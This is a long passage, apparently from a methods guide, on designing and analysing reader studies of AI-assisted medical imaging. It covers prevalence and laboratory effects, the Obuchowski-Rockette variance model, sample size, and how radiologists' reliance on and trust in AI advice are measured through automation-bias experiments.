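Researchers must also decide whether every reader sees every case. This is called a fully crossed study, and it gives the most information from a fixed number of cases. In a split-plot design, each group of readers has its own group of cases and reads all of them in both conditions. Gallas and colleagues divided 20 radiologists into four such groups. In *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (2022), Gallas estimates that this took less than half the readings of a fully crossed study and gave a more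 precise AUC, because a twentieth opinion on one mammogram adds less information than a first opinion on a new one. However, a split-plot study needs more cases. As a rule of thumb, Gallas recommends at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases for each reader, and at least three readers for each case.

Readers' performance can also change during a long session. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six earlier studies. Readers' sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points over a session of 100 chest CT scans, but rose by 15 points over sets of 27 mammograms. Most of the studies had used only a few different case orders, so harder or easier cases at the end may explain some of these changes. Shuffling the cases separately for each reader and spreading the two conditions evenly across each session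 would keep such changes from favouring either condition.

For each case, readers should first make the decision they would make in practice, such as whether to recall a woman for more tests, and then rate how suspicious the case looks. Researchers use the ratings to calculate the AUC, which the FDA prefers as part of the main result. They should calculate sensitivity and specificity from the decisions, because those are what affect patients.

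### Clinical history

In practice, a radiologist usually knows something about the patient and can look at earlier scans. Studies often withhold this information to keep the task simple and to isolate the effect of the image. The AI may then compensate for the missing information and so look more useful than it would be in a clinic.

It is unclear how much access to earlier mammograms affects radiologists' accuracy. A 2023 scoping review, *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?*, found that four of five studies showed no difference in diagnostic accuracy. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most previous research found that having earlier mammograms reduced false positives without changing sensitivity. But Trieu, Borecky and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic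 Performance of Radiologists*, analysed readings by 612 radiologists and found that sensitivity was 12.8% higher without earlier images than with earlier images from the same manufacturer's equipment.

Missing information can change individual decisions even if average accuracy stays the same. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) compared ten expert readers' decisions in the clinic with their decisions about the same mammograms in a test. Agreement was lowest when the test left out earlier images, although the gap was small and a different group of readers took that version. Boone and colleagues describe an experiment in which two doctors interpreted endoscopic ultrasound less accurately in the laboratory than in practice, and improved significantly once they had the clinical information. The safest choice is therefore to give readers the information they would have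 in the clinic, in both conditions.

### Reused test cases

Good test cases are expensive to collect, so companies want to reuse them. But if a company tests ten versions of its software on the same cases and submits the best one, that version scored highest partly by luck. If developers can see which cases the software got wrong, they can also adjust it to handle those cases without improving it on any others.

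The FDA discourages reusing test cases once the algorithm has changed. If only the display has changed, testing new readers on the same cases may be enough. A company that does reuse cases should draw them at random from a larger, growing collection, limit how often each one appears, and log every use. It should also show the developers only summary results, not the images. Reporting results for old and new cases separately also helps, because a better score on the old ones suggests the software has become tuned to them.

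### The prevalence effect

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to radiologists at work. They took 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and added them under invented names to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing that an added case was out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

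| | Routine work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were clearly visible to someone who expected cancer. The 30% is not the hospital's normal miss rate, because the researchers deliberately included some cancers that doctors had overlooked.

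Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the setting changed along with the prevalence. They could not have avoided this, since radiologists would notice if half their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory study with 1% prevalence would need thousands of healthy cases. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

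Laboratory experiments can vary prevalence alone. In Gallas and colleagues' studies with ordinary healthy cases, raising the share of cancer cases from 11% to 46% increased sensitivity on the digital images from 68% to 75% and reduced specificity from 61% to 53%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.02, so the radiologists were more willing to call a case positive but no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

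Hiding the prevalence from readers may not prevent this, because they can infer it from the cases they read. Willis (2012) studied junior doctors reading X-rays and concluded that they probably adjusted their threshold in response to the cases they had already seen.

The effect might seem harmless when readers judge the same enriched sample with and without AI, since both results would shift together. Gallas and colleagues' findings offer some support for this, as film and digital mammography compared similarly at every prevalence. But they didn't test AI, which has more missed cancers to catch when readers miss more. Suppose an AI flags 80% of the cancers that readers would miss, and readers accept half of those flags. With the miss rates from Evans and colleagues, the gain in sensitivity would be

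laboratory: 0.12 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

routine work: 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points

The laboratory study would then understate the benefit by more than half. But readers might accept fewer flags in routine work. The AI in the earlier screening example was wrong in 86% of its flags, but it would be wrong in only about 6% if half the cases had the disease. If the false alarms led readers to accept only one correct flag in five, the gain in routine work would equal the laboratory figure of 4.8 points. If they accepted fewer, the laboratory study would overstate the benefit. An enriched study alone can't show which of these will happen.

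### The laboratory effect

Readers may also behave differently because no patient depends on their answer. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. Boone and colleagues cite an earlier study of 27 readers in which sensitivity and specificity were both higher in clinical practice.

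Readers in a study probably recall more patients than they would in the clinic, because nobody will actually have to come back. Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, let five radiologists recall as many of 200 cases as they liked. They recalled between 18.5% and 34%, compared with an Australian guideline of 10% for first screenings. When the researchers later limited them to 10%, their median sensitivity fell from 80% to 55% and their specificity rose from 81% to 95%. An AI could therefore look valuable mostly for reducing false positives when recall is unlimited, and mostly for finding cancers when it is limited. The enriched sample and the lack of earlier images may also have raised the recall rate.

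Soh and colleagues doubt that the laboratory itself makes readers less accurate, noting that the radiologists in Gur and colleagues' study had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. When Soh and colleagues supplied the same information in both settings, readers tended to do better in the laboratory test than in the clinic. Agreement between test and clinic was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.77 for a second group of readers who took the same test twice.

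Readers may have been more accurate in the test partly because of how the cases were chosen. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had caught in the clinic and ten they had missed. Readers miss far fewer than half of cancers in practice, so they would probably have improved on a second reading in any setting. The agreement figures are more persuasive and suggest that a careful test can reproduce much of what a group of readers does at work.

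Where radiologists read a test set may have little effect on how well they do. In *Radiologist Self-training*, 335 Australian radiologists read test sets either at workshops or at their own workplaces, and the two groups' overall performance did not differ significantly. But both groups knew they were taking a test, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have read for real patients.

Technical differences between the laboratory and the clinic can also change a result. In the trial that supplied Gallas and colleagues' mammograms, digital images were clearly better than film for women with dense breasts (AUC 0.78 versus 0.68), but film did slightly better in all five laboratory studies. Gallas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences in statistical analysis and image processing. They didn't have the trial's processing software, and nobody had calibrated the monitors. A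 poor display could bias an AI study in the software's favor, because the software reads the image file directly while the radiologist works from the screen.

### Recognising a sound study

Readers of a published study can check these choices only if the authors report them. The FDA lists STARD 2015, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, among its references. STARD-AI extends that checklist to AI, and CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, covers imaging research. Both include items on where the data came from, how the authors separated training cases from test cases, and how they set the reference standard. A study can meet every item and still be poorly designed, but full reporting makes the flaws easier to find.

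A sound study of an AI that marks possible cancers on screening mammograms from the start of a reading might look like this. Twenty radiologists, with the same range of experience as the intended users, come from at least ten clinics and practise with the software on separate cases. They work in four groups of five, each with its own 40 cancers and 120 healthy cases. The cases come from hospitals that supplied no training data, and no earlier test has used them. The healthy cases include both ordinary and suspicious-looking mammograms. Biopsies confirm the cancers, and two years of follow-up confirm the healthy cases. Each radiologist reads all the group's cases twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart, in short sessions and in random order. Both times, the radiologist can see the patient's earlier mammograms and history. For each case, the radiologist decides whether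 to recall the woman and then rates the level of suspicion. The researchers fix the main measure and the analysis before the first reading, and they report sensitivity and specificity along with the AUC.

A weak study often has readers from a single hospital, perhaps the one that developed the software, or readers who helped set the reference standard. Readers may always use the AI on their second reading, with no control for the effect of practice or a second look. Sometimes the authors don't explain how they chose the cases or how often they had used them before. The unaided group may lack information that every clinic would have. The study may also present as a main result the share of alerts that were correct, taken without adjustment from a sample in which half the patients are ill.

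## Analysing a reader study

A study in which 10 radiologists each read 200 mammograms with and without AI produces 2,000 readings in each condition. Those readings hold less information than 2,000 independent ones would, because they come from only 200 women and 10 radiologists. If one cancer is almost invisible, all 10 radiologists may miss it, mostly because of that single hard case. A radiologist who is reluctant to recall women will affect all 200 of their readings.

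Ignoring this makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose 100 of the mammograms show cancer and the radiologists find 80% of them. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, would be 1.3 percentage points if all 1,000 readings of those cancers were independent. It would be 4 points if the ten radiologists always agreed, because nine of them would add no information. In real studies, the standard error falls between these extremes.

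Some published studies make the mistake of treating related observations as independent. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation* criticises a study of AI for animal X-rays in which 11 radiologists read many of the same 50 cases. The study tested more than 16,000 findings as if each were independent, so it probably overstated the statistical significance of its results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* found that many reports counted several teeth from one patient as separate observations. Reviews that combine studies can also be affected. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies of AI for finding lung nodules on CT. It warns that its margins of error are probably too narrow, because none of the seven studies reported how each reader did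 on each case.

### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published the standard solution in 1995, and other statisticians have since improved it. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set out the current version. The analysis starts with one AUC for each reader in each condition, so ten readers supply 20 numbers. The model splits each number into parts:

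AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here i is the condition (with or without AI) and j is the reader. μ is the overall average, and τᵢ is the effect of the condition, which is what the study is meant to measure. Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader. (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much the effect of the condition differs for reader j, since AI may help some readers more than others. The error εᵢⱼ arises because another sample of cases would have given a different AUC, and because the same reader may judge the same image differently on another day.

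The errors in a reader study are related because everyone reads the same cases, whereas a conventional analysis would assume they are unrelated. The model therefore includes three covariances, which measure how much two errors tend to go in the same direction.

| | Readers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | Same | Different |
| Cov2 | Different | Same |
| Cov3 | Different | Different |

To see what these do, take one reader's gain, which is the AUC with AI minus the AUC without it. Rⱼ appears in both and cancels out, so it doesn't matter that some radiologists are better than others. The variance of the gain is 2(σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1), where σ²TR and σ²ε are the variances of (τR)ᵢⱼ and εᵢⱼ. Cov1 reduces it because an easy set of cases raises both of the reader's AUCs and has less effect on the difference. The gains of two different readers have a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Averaging over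 J readers gives

variance of the average gain = (2/J) × [σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

and the standard error is the square root of this. For illustration, let σ²TR = 0.0002, σ²ε = 0.0010, Cov1 = Cov2 = 0.0005 and Cov3 = 0.0004. With 10 readers, the variance is

(2/10) × [0.0002 + 0.0010 − 0.0005 + 9 × 0.0001] = 0.00032

and the standard error is 0.018. If the study found an average gain of 0.03, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gains reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −0.006 to 0.066. The AI might not have helped at all.

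An analyst who treated the 20 AUCs as independent and assumed that AI helps every reader equally would calculate a standard error of 0.014. With 40 readers, the same method would give 0.007, less than half the correct figure of 0.015.

Many papers cite an older method, which Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published in 1992. It uses the jackknife, in which the analyst leaves out one case, recalculates the AUC, and repeats this for every case. If A is the AUC from all c cases and A₋ₖ is the AUC without case k, then case k gets the pseudovalue cA − (c − 1)A₋ₖ, which represents its contribution to the AUC. The analyst then runs a conventional analysis of variance on the pseudovalues. In a fully crossed study, this gives the same answer as the Obuchowski-Rockette method if both calculate the AUC in the same way and the latter also uses the jackknife to estimate its error variance and covariances. The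 Obuchowski-Rockette method is more general, since it allows other ways of estimating the error variance and covariances and covers split-plot designs.

### More readers or more cases

With the same illustrative values, adding readers soon stops helping:

| Readers | Standard error | Standard error with twice as many cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
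| 40 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.010 |

The floor of 0.014 is the square root of 2(Cov2 − Cov3). A sample may by chance contain cases on which the AI is unusually helpful. Every reader's measured gain is then too high, and adding readers who judge the same cases doesn't correct the error. Only adding cases can reduce it. Doubling the number of cases roughly halves σ²ε and the three covariances but leaves σ²TR unchanged. Ten readers with twice the cases do as many readings as 20 readers with the original set, and their result is more precise.

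Adding cases can't fully make up for having few readers either. If AI helps some radiologists more than others, a sample of ten may not be representative, and with these values the standard error would stay above 0.006 however many cases the ten read.

All this assumes that the result should apply to other readers and other cases, but a study can also aim for a result that applies only to its own readers. Hillis and Schartz use data from a comparison of two kinds of MRI for detecting a tear in the aorta, in which five radiologists read scans of 114 patients. They calculate that a similar study with five readers would need 213 cases to detect an AUC difference of 0.05 if the result should apply to other readers and cases, but 126 if it need only apply to those five readers. Both kinds of study are legitimate, but a hospital with different radiologists needs the first. Hillis and Schartz complain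 that authors too often don't say which kind they have done. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a study meant to generalise beyond its own readers.

### Gains in AUC and changes in decisions

A higher AUC doesn't show how readers' decisions changed. Overjet Periapical Radiolucency Assist, software the FDA cleared in 2023, marks dark areas around tooth roots on X-rays, which can be a sign of infection. According to the FDA clearance summary, reproduced by Innolitics, 19 dentists read 379 images in the company's reader study, and about half of the images showed such an area.

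| | Change with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | +0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| Sensitivity | +13.6 points | 11.0 to 16.5 |
| Specificity | −7.1 points (from 83.2% to 76.1%) | −9.9 to −4.2 |

The rise in AUC suggests that the dentists became better at telling the two kinds of image apart. But they also became more willing to call an image positive, which accounts for part of the gain in sensitivity and lowered specificity. The overall change looks good in this sample, with about 26 more true positives and 13 more false positives for each dentist. If only 10% of images showed a dark area and the dentists behaved in the same way, 1,000 images would yield 14 more true positives and 64 more false positives. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on the next step, which for a false positive could be anything from a second X-ray to an unnecessary root canal.

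AI for lung nodules may involve the same trade-off between sensitivity and false positives. Singh and colleagues found that AI raised radiologists' sensitivity by a relative 39% (confidence interval 8% to 79%). Four of the five studies that counted false positives found more of them with AI, but too few reported the figures needed to combine the results.

Researchers can guard against this by making both measures part of the main result. *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists*, a study with 12 readers, required sensitivity to be higher with AI and specificity to be non-inferior, meaning that a loss of 10 points or more could be ruled out. Reading time would be formally tested only if both tests succeeded. The choice of margin matters a great deal. Overjet would have narrowly met this one, since the confidence interval for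 its loss of specificity ended at 9.9 points.

A trade-off between sensitivity and specificity is often hard to check for in published studies. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies, only two of which gave confidence intervals for the difference between aided and unaided readers. Only one of the 23 studies that the reviewers could combine stated the threshold at which a rating counted as positive. Average sensitivity and specificity were both higher with AI, so a trade-off is not inevitable, but these averages mix different cancers, scans and thresholds.

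### Results for each reader

An average can hide readers who moved in opposite directions. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, had six radiologists read 258 scans, half of them showing cancer. The average AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953, which was statistically significant. Average sensitivity and specificity also rose, but not significantly. Two of the readers show how much this leaves out:

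| | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, 17 years' experience | 90.7%, 96.9% | 75.2%, 63.6% |
| General radiologist, 1 year's experience | 96.9%, 97.7% | 41.1%, 61.2% |

With the AI, the specialist caught more cancers but raised many more false alarms, and became slightly less accurate overall. The less experienced radiologist called most benign lesions suspicious without the AI, and did so less often with it. A clinic staffed by specialists might therefore get a different result from the study's average.

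Analysts can also err in the other direction, as the specialist's drop in specificity shows. Kwon and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for the drop, which is strong evidence of a real change, but a confidence interval of −27.8 to 5.1 points, which includes zero. Subtracting the ends of the two conditions' separate intervals gives exactly these limits. That calculation ignores the fact that the same person read the same scans twice, so the interval is far too wide.

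Results for individual readers are still noisy, and six readers are too few to show which kinds of radiologist benefit. A study of individual differences among 140 radiologists was better suited to showing this.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Another useful way to split the results is by whether the AI's answer was correct. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that suggests a diagnosis from recordings of a patient's voice. Thirty-two clinicians each assessed 25 people, choosing from seven categories. One to two weeks later, they saw their own answers alongside the AI's and could change their minds.

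| | Assessments | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 536 | 55.2% | 70.0% | +14.7 |
| AI wrong | 264 | 38.6% | 29.9% | −8.7 |
| All | 800 | 49.8% | 56.8% | +7.0 |

The clinicians corrected 99 errors and made 43 new ones. Even before they saw the AI's answer, they were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, presumably because those cases were harder. The fair comparison is therefore between their accuracy before and after within each row, not between the rows.

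The overall gain is a weighted average of the two changes:

0.67 × 14.7 − 0.33 × 8.7 = 7.0

This helps a hospital whose patients differ from those in the study. If the software were right only half the time there, and clinicians reacted to it as they did in the study, the gain would fall to about 3 points. Below an accuracy of about 37%, the software would do more harm than good.

The study had no group that took a second look without AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain all of the changes. Clinicians whose first answer was right changed it 5% of the time when the AI agreed with them, but switched to the AI's wrong answer 24% of the time when it disagreed.

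Hou and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals with a bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples of readers and patients from the real ones and recalculates the result. Their finding on serious disease shows why the bootstrap has to sample both. Sensitivity for cancers and precancerous lesions rose by 21 points across 128 assessments, but those assessments covered only 34 patients, and the confidence interval runs from 4 to 42 points.

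Kwon and colleagues found a similar pattern with breast ultrasound. On the 33 scans that the AI misclassified, the median number of the six radiologists who were right fell from three to two.

### Reading time

Kwon and colleagues also found that the median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3 with AI. All six radiologists had read the scans without AI first, so practice or memory may explain part of the drop. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports a crossover study in which pathologists took about 17% less time with AI after adjustment for the reading period, but the order of the sessions also affected their speed.

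How clinicians use the AI matters too. In Singh and colleagues' review, reading a CT scan took an average of 78 seconds longer when the AI served as a second reader, though the confidence interval included the possibility that reading was faster. When radiologists used AI from the start, they saved an average of 11 seconds, but the interval ran from about eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower, which is too wide to show whether using AI this way saves time.

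Even a real time saving may be too small to matter. A breast ultrasound examination takes 10 to 15 minutes, including scanning and reporting, so saving three seconds shortens it by less than 1%.

### Comparison with the AI alone

Reader studies often show that clinicians with AI do better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. In the voice study, the AI was right for 71% of the people assessed, and the clinicians who used it were right in 57% of their assessments. Kwon and colleagues' figures imply an accuracy of 87% for the AI alone, 84% for radiologists with it and 79% for radiologists without it.

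Such a gap means that readers could have gained more from the output than they did. It doesn't mean that a clinic should leave out the reader, because the comparison covers only the task in the study. A clinician at work can also examine the patient, ask questions and order another test.

Standalone results can also help explain a trade-off. Overjet's software alone had a sensitivity of 88%. The FDA summary gives its specificity as 8.2%, but the accompanying interval of 81.0% to 84.7% shows that this is a misprint for about 82%. The dentists had a specificity of 83% without the software and 76% with it, so dentists using the software raised false alarms more often than either did alone. This would happen if dentists kept most of their own positive calls and added some of the software's. The standalone test used a larger set of images, so the comparison is only approximate.

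### Sample size

To decide how many readers and cases they need, researchers estimate the variances and covariances in the formula and choose the smallest gain they want to detect. They also choose the power, the chance of a statistically significant result if that gain is real. They usually choose 80%, which requires a standard error no larger than the gain divided by about 2.8.

For a gain of 0.05, the limit is 0.018, which the ten readers in the worked example just meet. For a gain of 0.03, it is 0.011. No number of readers could meet that limit with the original cases, and ten readers would need nearly four times as many cases.

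With the variances from the aortic MRI study, Hillis and Schartz calculate these combinations for a difference of 0.05:

| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 7 | 148 |
| 8 | 134 |

They recommend setting the target at the smallest difference that would matter clinically. If that makes the study too expensive, researchers can raise the target, but they may then miss a useful gain. *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians* describes a study of stroke software with 10 readers and 54 cases, enough to detect an AUC difference of 0.095, about twice the gain in the Overjet study. Many studies have few readers or few cases. The medians in Zhao and colleagues' review were 5.5 readers and about 160 images.

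A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, and the confidence interval is more informative. In the aortic MRI study, the difference was 0.044, with an interval from just below zero to 0.088, so the two kinds of scan could have been equally good, or one could have been much better than the other.

Researchers often take their estimates from a pilot study, but a small pilot is too imprecise to set the target gain. The textbook chapter *Sample size estimation* calls choosing this target the difficult but critical part. If an AI's true gain is 0.02 and a pilot with five readers has a standard error of 0.021, as in the earlier table, about one such pilot in 13 would show a gain of 0.05 or more by chance. A main study planned to have 80% power to detect a gain of 0.05 would have only about 20% power to detect the true gain. About one pilot in six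 would show no gain at all, and the company might drop a useful product. Since companies are more likely to continue after an encouraging pilot, the pilots behind large studies will tend to overestimate the gain.

A small pilot also gives a poor estimate of how much the gain varies between readers. With five readers, the 95% confidence interval for a variance runs from about a third to eight times the estimate. Combining estimates from several similar studies would be safer, but Hillis and Schartz note that authors rarely publish them.

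## Measuring radiologists' trust in AI and their reliance on it

When clinicians using AI do worse than the AI alone, they have ignored some of its correct advice, followed some of its wrong advice, or both. Asking them whether they trust the AI won't show which, because trust is an attitude, while reliance is how much the AI's output changes what a clinician does. A radiologist can have one without the other.

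### Trust in surveys and interviews

Most researchers measure trust by asking clinicians how much they trust the AI. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used self-reports such as rating scales. Fewer looked at behaviour, or at whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's accuracy.

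A typical trust scale runs from 0 (no trust) to 5 (absolute trust). *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used one with 94 radiographers and radiography students, who looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified radiographers. The fall was appropriate, but both groups' trust was still high for software that was wrong so often.

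Interviews can show what people base their trust on. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI. All 18 said saving time would affect whether they used a system, and 17 named accuracy or reliability. Sixteen said it mattered which institution was behind the software, and nine wanted to know how it had been made or how it reached its conclusions. Seven worried that radiologists would come to depend on AI too much, though they mostly saw this as a future problem. One expected the opposite, that trying to catch the AI's mistakes would keep radiologists alert. These answers help explain why a department buys one product and not another, but they can't show whether any of the 18 would notice when the AI flagged something incorrectly.

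Radiologists can trust AI advice less than a colleague's and still rely on it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants believed that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but their own diagnoses were about equally accurate under either label, and wrong advice misled them under both.

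Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, while another 28% rejected all the wrong advice. Each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so chance alone could produce a similar split even if all the radiologists were equally likely to follow it. If every radiologist had an even chance of going wrong on each piece, 25% would go wrong twice and 25% not at all.

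### Switch rates and override rates

The most direct way to measure reliance is a sequential reader study, which records each clinician's answer before and after they see the AI's output. Researchers can then calculate how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer when it disagrees with theirs, separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Ideally the first rate is high and the second low. A single overall switching rate hides the difference between a clinician who is good at judging the AI's advice and one who follows all of it.

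In Rainey and colleagues' study, students said that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was right, its feedback raised accuracy by similar amounts, 13 percentage points for students and 15 for radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 10 points for students and 4 for radiographers. Changing their minds more often seems to have hurt the students' accuracy without any benefit, although the groups were small and each person read only three examinations.

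Switch rates don't count cases where readers keep their answer but change how confident they are in it. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten radiology residents to read 112 mammography examinations, then reread them four weeks later with a commercial AI and their own first answers in view. They rated each breast on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, on which each category corresponds to a recommended next step. The residents changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their level of confidence in 19.2%. They had to give a reason for each change. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, point out that when only the residents' confidence had changed, the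 reason was trust in the AI 83% of the time. No group reread the images without AI, so a second look may explain some of the changes.

In everyday practice, hospitals don't usually record what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's output, but they can still calculate the override rate, the share of the AI's findings that radiologists reject. If 10 of every 100 findings are wrong, a radiologist who judged every finding correctly would reject 10%. A higher rate means that radiologists are rejecting some correct findings, and a lower rate means that they are accepting some wrong ones. Even a rate of exactly 10% could come from rejecting 10 correct findings and accepting all the wrong ones.

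### The standard experiment with wrong advice

AI software that is good enough to sell makes few mistakes, so a study would need very many cases to show how radiologists respond to those mistakes. Researchers often create the mistakes themselves. They choose cases with a known answer, attach a correct suggestion to most and an incorrect one to the rest, and tell the radiologists that all the suggestions come from an AI. They may begin with a run of correct suggestions so that the radiologists come to trust the system. They then compare the radiologists' accuracy on cases with correct and incorrect suggestions.

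In the best-known early study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
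| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The drop was smaller for the most experienced radiologists, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the suspicion of cancer, which in practice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

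The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is between right and wrong AI suggestions, rather than between wrong suggestions and none, so it includes the help they got from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. The AI was simulated, and a real product would probably make different mistakes, perhaps on mammograms that radiologists also find difficult.

Average accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' average accuracy would be 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or about 62%. If they reacted in the same way to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, it would be about 77%. But readers who notice many mistakes may grow suspicious, so the experiment could overstate how often AI misleads people and understate how readily they follow a rare error. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) classes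 simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

### Mistakes by real software

More recent experiments have used the mistakes of commercial products. For *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues collected 20 brain scans from a clinic that routinely used AI to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On ten of the scans, the software had wrongly marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel. Nine readers assessed every scan twice, with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. The table shows how often they were certain that there was no aneurysm in the places the AI had wrongly marked.

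| Readers (three in each group) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 63% | 23% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |

The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false marks, compared with 9 of 30 when they read the same places without AI. However, they found every aneurysm with the AI and only 69% without it. This trade-off would be less favorable in a clinic, because about 2% of people have an aneurysm, compared with at least half of the patients in this study.

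Two of the nine readers said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. They would be relying on the AI without trusting it, and no trust questionnaire would detect this.

Readers can also miss a cancer because the AI didn't flag it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged the mammograms without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's news report on the full results published in July 2026. With the AI, the readers also looked at fewer points per second and spent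 slightly less time on each.

Part of that 32-point fall may have another cause. Readers also called fewer mammograms abnormal among 14 from healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, which raised specificity from 21% to 39%. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would have lowered their sensitivity regardless of what the AI did. Or they may have been reassured by low scores beside the marks, since the software marked anything that scored at least 10 out of 100. A second unaided reading would have helped to separate these explanations. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that only trainees are at risk.

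AI can change where radiologists look without harming their performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. If readers focus on the areas the AI marks, they will find more of the cancers it marks but may miss more of those it doesn't.

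### The right category but the wrong treatment plan

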